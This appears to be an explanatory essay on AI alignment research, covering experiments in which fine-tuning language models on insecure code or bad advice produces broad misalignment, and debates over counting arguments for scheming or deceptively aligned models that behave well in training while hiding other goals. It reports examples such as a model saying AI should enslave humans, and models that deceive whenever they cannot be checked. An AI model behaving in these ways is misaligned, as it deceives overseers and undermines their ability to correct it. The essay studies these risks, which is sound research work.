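Adding random noise shows which behaviors lie near a pretrained model, but not which one training produces when several fit the same data. Research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on harmful answers in one domain makes it behave badly in many others, addresses that question more directly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did, and training on secure code didn't have this effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour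 and colleagues (2025) found similar broad misalignment after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects.

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn a *general* rule, to give bad answers on every subject, or a *narrow* one, to give bad answers about medicine and good ones elsewhere. The networks that follow each rule are separate subsets of those that fit the medical data. Covering more inputs can't enlarge a region of parameter space, but both rules cover every input, so we can't use that principle to determine which has more volume.

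### Forcing a model to stay narrow

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules directly in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

They first tried to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. General misalignment fell to 0% only when they diluted the bad advice about twelvefold, and at that dilution the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

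A penalty on changes outside medicine worked better. The training loss became

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta D$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical answers, $D$ is the average KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on advice about other subjects, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and misaligned answers to none of the general questions.

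With a weaker penalty, some models only looked narrowly misaligned. They scored 0% for misalignment on the general questions, but became generally misaligned when Soligo and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuned parameters by a constant to strengthen their effect. These models had learned general misalignment too weakly for it to show in their answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the parameters no longer made the models generally misaligned, and Soligo and colleagues used the models trained with this stronger penalty in their comparisons.

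Training repeatedly on very few examples, about 4 for the smallest adapter and 15 to 25 for a larger one, also produced narrow models without a penalty. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues made a general and a narrow version of each of three kinds of fine-tuning, all applied to the 24th of the model's 48 layers. One kind was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals. The other two were low-rank adapters, of rank 1 and rank 32, which add the product of two thin matrices to the frozen original weights. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

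A solution is more *efficient* if it reaches a lower loss for a given size of change. Soligo and colleagues scaled each solution by a range of constants and measured the loss on the medical training data at each resulting parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters). The general solutions reached a lower loss than the narrow ones, even when each was at its best norm, and the best norm was typically smaller for the general solutions.

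*Stability* is how slowly the loss on the same data rises when noise is added. If $x$ is the list of fine-tuned parameters and $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, the perturbed solution is

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (all noise). If $y$ is as long as $x$, this rotates the solution by an angle whose sine is $\varepsilon$ and leaves its length unchanged. At any given noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution in all three kinds of fine-tuning.

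Soligo and colleagues then removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to general misalignment. Some movement was expected, because the penalty had been keeping the models away from where the medical loss would have taken them, but they moved to the general solution rather than to a better narrow one. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow, so training can move a model in either direction.

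Other experiments also suggest that the general solution is hard to avoid without changing what training rewards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice while varying the schedule of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. According to the conference abstract, none of 29 schedules produced clearly better general behavior at a similar or lower training loss. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraints on the model's internal features prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training, with the constraints still in place.

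### Why neither measure is a volume

Each measure relates to one factor in a region's volume. Suppose we draw fine-tuned parameters from a Gaussian centered on zero, where the original model is unchanged. The probability of landing in a region is roughly the density there times the region's size. At distance $R$ from the center, the density is proportional to $e^{-R^2/2s^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of each parameter. The density is therefore higher at a solution with a smaller norm. If the general solution were $10s$ from the center and the narrow one $12s$, the density would be $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion, times as high at the general solution.

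But for a steering vector with 5,000 numbers, a difference of only 1% in the regions' widths could reverse this.

Stability is related to a region's width. To convert it into a radius, we would have to fix a loss tolerance and find the noise level $\varepsilon$ at which each solution exceeds it. Suppose the general solution could be rotated until $\varepsilon = 0.5$ before exceeding the tolerance, and the narrow one until $\varepsilon = 0.45$. With 5,000 parameters, the general solution's cone of directions would be about $10^{229}$ times as large if these limits were the same in every direction. The limits probably vary by direction, and random directions tend to miss the longest parts of a region.

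Both measures also use the loss on medical answers, so the region they measure doesn't match the general disposition. A perturbed general model might still give bad medical advice but no longer behave badly elsewhere, and it would still count as intact in the stability test. That test is local, so it can't measure the total volume of narrow misalignment. Each comparison is also limited to the small space of steering vectors or adapters, not the full parameter space.

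The results are still relevant to singular learning theory's formula for the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, in which more data eventually favors the solution with the lower loss. Here the general solution already has the lower loss, so if training followed the formula, more bad medical advice would favor it even more strongly. The narrow solution can be favored only if the training data or the penalty raises the loss for bad behavior outside medicine.

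### Why would the general rule fit medical data better?

The general rule fits the medical data better, which is surprising because a more specialized rule is usually more accurate but less simple. Members of the team suggested that the narrow rule needs a *gate*, an internal check for whether a question is about medicine, and that the gate is sometimes wrong. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements.

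For example, a general model might give each bad medical answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.105. A narrow model might give the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 98% of the questions, but misclassify the other 2% as non-medical and give the bad answer a probability of only 0.001 on those. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.93, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.188.

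Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, but the gate can raise the loss even without making outright mistakes. For example, a question about jaw pain could be medical or dental. If a model is only 95% sure which rule applies and scales down the probability of the bad answer to match, its loss rises by about 0.05. If this explanation is right, a narrow model's confidence in bad answers will fall as questions look less medical, which researchers could check.

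The higher loss could also come from the penalty itself. Adding a second objective usually makes a model somewhat worse at the first, so the best narrow solution might fit the medical data better than the ones Soligo and colleagues found. Their models reverted to general misalignment after they removed the penalty, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

One small change can make a model behave badly on many subjects, which the gate doesn't explain. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them. On this view, training on bad medical advice makes a malicious character more likely, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects. This would fit the earlier discussion of simplicity bias, because if a model already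 represents malicious people, making it malicious in general takes a shorter addition than making it malicious only about medicine.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into separate features, and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. A reward carries much less information than a full example answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

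Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. The malicious alternative therefore doesn't depend on developers first teaching the model to be a well-behaved assistant.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. Models store more features than they have separate directions for, so the features overlap. They argue that strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens harmful ones that overlap with it. They found that features tied to the training data were closer to harmful features when the data caused emergent misalignment than when it didn't. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%.

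Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the model doesn't switch to a different persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test question was from its average representation of the training questions. The greater the distance, the less harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The general rule therefore seems to weaken on questions unlike the training data, rather than apply uniformly as "be bad at everything" would.

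### What survives the criticism

Several studies in 2026 questioned the size and robustness of emergent misalignment. Most experiments use another language model to judge the answers, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that the choice of judge and cutoff could change the misalignment rate for the same answers from 3.7% to 12.9%. Training on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, also produced rates of about 5%. A difference of a few percentage points between two models is therefore weak evidence, but these problems are too small to account for a rise from 0% to 40%.

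In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They excluded test items from the same domain as the training data and measured each increase in bad behavior as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The average increase was near zero for the controls, but ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 for the models trained on bad answers.

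Qwen3.8-27B may have the lowest figure because the fine-tuning adapters reached only some of its unusual components. Ministral-3-14B has the highest figure, but it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, which could account for part of that figure. Model size had no clear relationship with the effect.

The kind of bad behavior varied too. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions most studies use, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviors. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions but had become more discriminatory. "General misalignment" thus covers several different dispositions, and a single score can't show which one a model has.

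Claims about how quickly misalignment disappears have held up less well. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behavior with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) initially found that a model recovered after 40 examples of good financial advice and then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself.

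The format of the training data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test questions substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment, and that this explains much of the disagreement about whether mixing in harmless data prevents it.

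Low scores on the standard questions can also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when it was told to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned. A score of 0%, like that of the narrow medical models, therefore doesn't rule out misalignment on general questions that resemble the training data.

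In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) found a simple way to reduce this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad advice and added 1,080 ordinary requests with good answers. In one version, half of the added examples were copies of the other half with a sentence from the bad-advice prompts attached, such as a description of the user's medical situation. The copies still had good answers, so the training data no longer paired these contexts only with bad ones. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

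| Bad advice | Added examples | General questions | General questions after a sentence about the domain | Questions in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | None | 36.0 | 63.4 | 91.3 |
| Security | Ordinary | 1.9 | 18.9 | 93.8 |
| Security | With context | 1.2 | 2.6 | 92.9 |
| Legal | None | 37.7 | 69.5 | 94.1 |
| Legal | Ordinary | 2.9 | 41.9 | 94.1 |
| Legal | With context | 1.7 | 6.1 | 93.9 |
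| Medical | None | 34.4 | 75.3 | 98.3 |
| Medical | Ordinary | 5.6 | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Medical | With context | 6.0 | 12.8 | 98.6 |

In the rows with no added examples, ordinary training on bad advice leads to general misalignment, as Soligo and colleagues found. But just 540 examples with added context, out of 6,480, were enough to make the model mostly narrow without a penalty. A narrow disposition can therefore be easy to reach with the right data even if training rarely produces it by default. Mai and Kaczér tested only one model, and some misalignment remained, especially after medical cues.

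### Would a good disposition spread as easily?

If training favors general rules, good behavior taught in one domain might also spread to others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, using a version of Mistral-7B trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained it on 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 examples of good responses to one type of harmful request, either harassment or illegal activity. They repeated this with responses based on four sets of principles: consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and obedience to humans.

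All of the resulting models were much safer across many types of harmful request. Even the least safe had an unsafe response rate about 56 percentage points below the original model's. The models also became safer on types of request that Del Pinal and colleagues had removed from the training data, such as requests for misinformation. Models trained on a representative mixture of harmful requests were safer still.

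A model could get this result by learning only to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, which is much simpler than having good values. To look for a more specific effect, Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on consequentialist responses about harassment or illegal activity tended to agree more with utilitarian statements, and those trained on duty-based responses tended to agree more with statements about moral rules. The obedient models' answers matched their principles less clearly. Training therefore affected more than refusal, although agreeing with a statement is weak evidence of how a model would act.

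Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on harmless examples unrelated to alignment could restore its good behavior, which suggests that good behavior can also spread. But the model had behaved well before they misaligned it, and returning to an existing disposition may be much easier than acquiring a better one.

Good behavior before fine-tuning doesn't seem to protect a model from misalignment either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different pretraining, some of which behaved much better than others before fine-tuning. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. The tendency to learn general rules can therefore cause broad misalignment if one part of the training data rewards bad behavior.

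The gate explanation also doesn't tell us whether training will produce "be honest" or "say what people want to hear", because neither rule needs a gate. "Be honest only when someone can check" does need one. If the gate explanation is right, this rule would fit consistently honest training data slightly worse than unconditional honesty, because the model would sometimes misjudge whether anyone could check. Honesty would then have an advantage over this one kind of deception. But if raters sometimes reward false answers that they can't check, unconditional honesty would fit those examples worse, and the advantage could disappear.

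## What do arguments from the number of possible goals assume?

Which rule a model learns from ambiguous data is partly an empirical question. But some researchers expect training to miss the intended values simply because a model could have so many others instead. This is called a *counting argument*.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a careful version of this argument about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, a limited stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. A model could do well without scheming if it valued coins, something that nearly always goes along with coins, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because collecting coins now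 would keep developers from changing that goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well, and other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

The same reasoning applies to alignment in general, and it has three premises:

1. Many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training.
2. Very few of these are the goals its developers intended.
3. Training draws from the possibilities roughly in proportion to their numbers.

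If $N_W$ networks that fit the training data have wrong goals and $N_I$ have the intended ones, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{intended})} = \frac{N_W}{N_I} \times \frac{\bar p_W}{\bar p_I}$$

where $\bar p_W$ and $\bar p_I$ are the average probabilities that training produces any particular network of each kind. Counting gives only the first ratio. The third premise amounts to assuming that the second ratio is close to 1, or at least not small enough to cancel the first.

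### Carlsmith's own doubts

Carlsmith calls the direct step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" the *strict* counting argument. He compares it to guessing that a man named Bob went to a Chinese restaurant for dinner because the area has ten of them for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio doesn't matter much. Carlsmith is more persuaded by a vaguer, *hazy* version, in which a model could end up scheming in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training would avoid it. He describes this version as unprincipled and informal.

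He also warns against ignoring how strongly training selects among goals. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, which is his illustrative ratio. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million steps.

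But halving the set helps only if the steps remove a larger share of schemers than of non-schemers. If schemers gave the same outputs in training as models with the intended goal, training on that data could not separate them by their outputs. Training could still favor non-schemers for other reasons. For example, Carlsmith thinks it might do so because scheming takes extra computation.

### The same argument predicts overfitting

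Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that *overfits*, meaning it fits the training data but fails on new inputs, can do almost anything on the new inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so training should produce one.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions answer all 992 training problems correctly. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of the functions would get more than half of the other problems right. Yet trained networks generalize, so the second ratio in the formula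 must be small enough to cancel an enormous first ratio.

The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions that overfit, but Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks usually generalize better. The poisoning experiments by Huang and colleagues found bad solutions close to the good ones, so a lack of bad solutions can't explain why the parody fails.

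### Is there a neutral way to count?

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because people design dice to land on each face equally often. It fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

The rule also gives different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. In Bertrand's paradox, which they cite, we draw a random straight line from edge to edge of a circle and ask how often it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

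The threshold unit has the same problem. Suppose the developer wants it to compute AND, and its training data again have two examples, output 0 when both inputs are off and output 1 when both are on.

| What we treat as equally likely | Chance of AND |
|---|---|
| "AND" and "not AND" | 50% |
| The four functions that fit | 25% |
| Equal volumes, with inputs coded as −1 and +1 | 14.4% |
| Equal volumes, with inputs coded as 0 and 1 | 9.6% |

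The bottom two rows differ from the others because their volume is fixed once a developer has chosen the input coding and the initialization measure, regardless of how we describe the possibilities.

A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defends counting arguments by saying that the choice of measure hardly matters, because the intended values get a small share under every reasonable one. If that were true, it would be some evidence that those values are hard to hit. But if only *most* measures give a small share, we have to decide how to count measures, which is the same problem as choosing a measure in the first place. Nobody has worked out the share under any measure that starts from a pretrained language model, which already represents a great deal about human values.

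### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made a counting argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He used *deceptive alignment* to mean that a model looks aligned on its training data because it is trying to look aligned for some further purpose. In his analogy, a model could resemble Jesus Christ, who wants exactly what God wants; Martin Luther, who looks up what God wants in the Bible; or Blaise Pascal, who behaves well because he expects punishment otherwise. He counted one way to be a Christ, several ways to be a Luther, and many more ways to be a Pascal, because a Pascal could care about anything.

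In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had rebutted a cruder argument than his. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, and said he was counting the programs or parameter settings that implement them. He gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. A huge number of programs compute that line, including short programs padded with material that has no effect, even though the line is a single function and countless others memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

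Another commenter gave a numerical version of the argument, treating a network's memory as a computer file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of the training data takes up half of the file, the other half can contain anything, which gives $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ possible files. If a general rule takes only 1,000 bytes, $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ files contain it. That is $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ times as many files, even though the table allows far more different behaviors on new inputs. Madhow and Wang's proof about random ReLU networks uses the same idea, with switched-off units in place of unused memory.

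This answers the parody, because counting programs correctly predicts that networks will generalize. The failure of the overfitting argument therefore doesn't show that every counting argument fails.

Belrose responded that moving the count to parameter space turns the argument into an empirical claim that could easily be false. It is clear why someone would think there are more schemer-like functions, but it isn't clear why schemers should take up more parameter settings. She also wouldn't call the correct calculation a counting argument, because it uses the distribution that networks actually start from and doesn't need the principle of indifference. Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, similarly thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, including all the copies that a network's symmetries create.

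Nobody has made that estimate. Hubinger accepts in principle a count over parameter settings, but thinks researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to do one. He usually reasons about simpler stand-ins, such as computer programs weighted by length. He acknowledged in a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that he has no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks, and that several of his assumptions could be wrong.

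### What a schemer costs in bits

If short programs have more copies, counting and simplicity are closely related. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, calls them two sides of the same coin. A program that works with any goal has more copies than one that requires the goal to be "helpfulness", because the part of its memory that stores the goal can take any value.

Suppose helpfulness takes 20 bits to specify, and a model can be a schemer whatever values those bits take. Schemers then outnumber helpful models by $2^{20}$, or about a million to one. But a schemer also has to work out that it is in training, decide that good behavior serves its goal, and watch for a chance to stop. If this takes 30 bits that a helpful model doesn't need, helpful models outnumber schemers by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to one.

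Byrnes answers that people who worry about scheming have in mind powerful future systems that will already be able to plan and deceive, so we should compare only models that have these abilities. The bits needed to specify the abilities then no longer affect the comparison, just as when we use the conditional share. But this removes only the bits needed to be able to scheme. Connecting that ability to a goal so that the model uses it throughout training may take additional bits, and nobody knows how many.

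The comparison with overfitting also becomes weaker. A network that memorizes 992 addition problems has to store about 14 bits per answer, or around 14,000 bits in total. A schemer can add the same way an honest model does and give the right answer for a different reason, so it doesn't need to memorize anything. Simplicity bias is therefore a strong reason to expect a network to learn addition, but a much weaker reason to expect it to have a particular motive for answering correctly.

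Belrose and Pope object that this kind of calculation assumes a separate "goal slot", a part of the model whose contents could be swapped while everything else stayed the same. They think a goal is usually just a convenient description of how a system behaves. If they are right, counting goals is just counting behaviors, and the parody applies to it directly.

To show how a built-in objective can differ from what a system does overall, they describe a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect the planner, given enough plans, to pick odd ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to plot against the hospital to avoid lawsuits. The example shows that a system can have an internal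 objective without scheming, but it doesn't rule out that other such systems would scheme. A commenter also notes that people seem to have goals, and that some changes to a person's brain would lead them to pursue different ones.

### Is a schemer's goal simpler?

Carlsmith discusses simplicity as a separate argument. Because schemers can have so many different goals, training could select one with a very simple goal, whereas the intended goal is fixed, however complicated it is.

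He thinks a simpler goal would save very few parameters. A concept like honesty might take up to a million parameters to represent, but a schemer needs the concept too, because it has to understand what its developers want. The only extra parameters are the ones that make the model pursue honesty, which people sometimes picture as a *pointer* to a concept the model already has. If a model had $2^{50}$ concepts and an efficient way of labeling them, the average label would be at most 50 bits long. At one bit per parameter, a simpler goal would save about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

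Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why simplicity matters, and Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. A simpler goal might free up parameters that the model could use to earn more reward, in which case 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. Or training might favor simple models regardless of reward, as random draws do. Each bit saved then doubles the volume, so if training sampled by volume, a goal that was 50 bits simpler would be about $10^{15}$ times as likely. The importance of the 50 bits therefore depends on how closely training follows volume.

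A strong preference for simple goals would also imply that if "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins would produce a model with that goal, even if hydrogen never mattered during training. Carlsmith doubts this. The implication might be avoided if models find it easier to adopt goals that were important in training. But the intended goal and the reward were both important in training, so this would make non-schemers more likely too.

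Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their version, an overfitting network could output the same thing for every new input, which is simpler than answering correctly, so simplicity should favor overfitting. This reasoning is wrong because it includes the simple rule for new inputs but leaves out the 14,000 bits needed to store the memorized answers.

### Simple rules that nobody intended

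The replies to the parody depend on simplicity bias. The experiments with random networks show that simple functions can have far more volume than complex ones, which is enough to reject a count that weights all functions equally. But they don't show that the simplest rule that fits the data is the one developers want.

Belrose and Pope come close to claiming this when they write that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize "the way humans want", arguing that deep learning wouldn't be economically useful otherwise. A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that the bias almost certainly has nothing to do with human wishes as such. When a network generalizes badly, developers guess what was missing from the data, collect more varied examples and try again. Useful networks result from this process as well as from the bias. The process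 works best for failures that developers can see, so it is less reassuring about a model that behaves well whenever they are looking.

A video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which came up in the same debate, illustrates both points. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Going right was presumably simpler, and it fit the training data perfectly. When the coin was somewhere else in a few percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go to the coin. An enormous number of bizarre rules would also have fit the new data, but the agent learned none of them.

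Treating every rule as equally likely would have predicted a bizarre rule in both cases. Simplicity bias explains why the agent went wrong in an understandable way and why a little more data corrected it. Developers therefore need to find data for which the intended rule is the simplest one that fits.

Byrnes doubts that this example extends to schemers. The game agents couldn't reason about their own training, so a wrong goal led to wrong behavior that more data could correct. A capable schemer would go to the coin wherever it was, whatever its real goal. The first premise of the counting argument therefore depends heavily on the model's abilities. Varied data quickly reduces the number of goals that fit if the agent can't scheme, but may hardly reduce it for a capable schemer. Byrnes accepts that if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence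 of danger.

### Aiming at a small target

The debate resumed in 2025 over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book's online supplement says an AI might pursue something its developers didn't train it to pursue because "there are many ways to perform well in training." In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill replied that if he fired a gun, most directions he could fire in would miss the target, but that this is little evidence about whether he would hit it if he were aiming.

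For example, a target one meter across and 50 meters away takes up about one in 40,000 of all the directions a gun could point, but a competent shooter would hit it almost every time.

Defenders of the small-target argument answer that aiming training at the intended values doesn't help if training can't reach them. They think it can't, because developers have no training signal that reliably picks out those values. Training on human ratings rewards whatever raters like, and a model trained to imitate people also learns their inconsistencies. Competence is easier to train because almost any training on hard problems rewards it.

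This may be right, but it is no longer a counting argument. The Moon takes up about one in 200,000 directions, so by that measure it is only a fifth the size of the target 50 meters away. It is much harder to hit because it is far beyond the gun's range. Competent language models also occupy an extremely small part of parameter space, yet developers train them routinely. If honesty is harder to reach than fluency, that is probably because training gives much better feedback about fluency.

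The exchange continued under Rob Bensinger's post *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger, a colleague of the book's authors, cited a clarification that they consider current alignment work relevant to superintelligence but insufficient for it. MacAskill answered that this doesn't explain how anyone can be so confident that the work will be insufficient, especially if developers can use advanced AI to help with it. He doesn't conclude that the danger is small. He had put the risk at 1% to 10% elsewhere, and in the same reply he called the situation crazy and supported having the option to slow AI development.

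### What volume could and couldn't settle

To test the first premise, researchers would have to find out which goals occur among the networks that fit the training data. They would need test situations in which schemers behave differently, or a way to identify goals from a model's internal signals. Measuring the volume of parameter space that produces good behavior on ordinary inputs wouldn't help, because a successful schemer behaves well on those inputs and would be included in that volume.

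The second premise depends on the volume of each kind of goal, because a single goal could take up more of parameter space than a million others put together. None of the volume studies measured this. Soligo and colleagues compared only bad dispositions, so their results don't show whether intended values have more or less volume than a schemer's.

Even a good measurement of these volumes would not settle whether the third premise is true, because training can easily reach some behaviors that random draws or noise almost never produce, at least when the data directly reward them.

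Volume could matter more when the training data don't distinguish between two dispositions, because which one the network learns then depends on whatever else training favors. Honesty and skilled deception would be such a case if they led to the same answers on every training example. The experiments so far can't show whether training would favor the disposition that occupies more volume, because they compared networks' answers but not the reasons behind them.

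## Can a measured volume be turned into a number for how hard an alignment target is to reach?

If training sampled networks by volume, we could get the number from a single division. Suppose the networks that fit the training data have a volume of $10^{-1000}$, and those that also have the intended disposition have a volume of $10^{-1006}$. The conditional share is then

$$\Pr(D \mid F) = \frac{10^{-1006}}{10^{-1000}} = 10^{-6}$$

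and about one training run in a million would produce the intended disposition.

The chance that training produces a disposition depends only on the disposition's volume divided by the volume of all networks that fit the data. If these volumes were $10^{-100{,}000{,}006}$ and $10^{-100{,}000{,}000}$, the chance would still be one in a million. A disposition with a volume of $10^{-30}$ is a far bigger target, but if the networks that fit the data have a volume of $10^{-10}$, training would produce it only once in $10^{20}$ runs. The tiny probability of drawing a working language model at random is therefore not a measure of how hard it is to make that model honest.

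### Closing the gap with evidence

If one in a million networks has the intended disposition, singling out that disposition takes about 20 bits of information. Developers can provide this information with *discriminating examples*, meaning examples that networks with the intended disposition fit but some other networks don't. If half of the remaining other networks fail an example, adding it to the training data doubles the odds of the intended disposition. The odds start at 1 to 999,999, so 20 such examples bring them to about even, and ten more raise them to about 1,000 to 1.

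Weaker examples also work, but developers need more of them. If each example rules out only 1% of the remaining networks, reaching even odds takes about 1,375 examples. An example that every remaining network fits doesn't help.

This calculation assumes that new examples keep eliminating the remaining networks at the same rate, but examples may never eliminate some of them. Suppose one in 10,000 of the networks that fit the data behaves well whenever developers could notice and badly otherwise, and so passes every example that developers can write and score. Even if developers eliminated all the other unintended networks, these would outnumber the intended ones by 100 to 1, so the chance of success would never rise above about 1%.

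### Six orders of magnitude against millions

The gap in this example is six orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose warn that the basic radius estimate of a volume is very probably "millions of orders of magnitude too small", because random directions miss the longest parts of a region. Their own method reduces this error by an unknown amount.

Errors could partly cancel when we divide one estimate by another. But if each estimate is too small by ten million orders of magnitude, the two errors must differ by no more than one order of magnitude, or one part in ten million, for the ratio to be right to within a factor of ten.

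It would be better to estimate the ratio directly, without estimating either volume. In principle, researchers could sample networks that fit the data and count how many have the disposition. If one in a million of these networks had it, they would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Researchers could need far fewer samples if they could score how strongly each network shows the disposition. They would first find the score that one in ten fitting networks reaches. They would then sample only fitting networks above that score, find the score that one in ten of those reaches, and repeat. After six stages, they would have the score that one in a million fitting networks reaches. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, or 6,000 in total, the sampling error in the final ratio would be about 23%. Engineers use a similar method to estimate the chance of rare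 failures.

The samples are hard to draw because they must come from all the networks that fit the data, in proportion to volume. Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler either drifted away from a billion-parameter model or stopped responding to the loss. The staged method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the disposition, but a model that lies only when it is safe to lie might score the same as an honest one at every stage.

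### How many examples does a small target need?

Another way to express difficulty is as the number of training examples needed to make success likely. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues proved a bound on this number for guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits all the training data.

Suppose the target is a rule for giving yes-or-no answers, and a random network follows it on every input with probability $2^{-B}$, which makes it a $B$-bit target. A network that follows the rule always fits the training data, so guess and check stops, on average, within about $2^B$ draws. We can treat it as choosing from a list of about $2^B$ networks drawn before anyone looked at the data.

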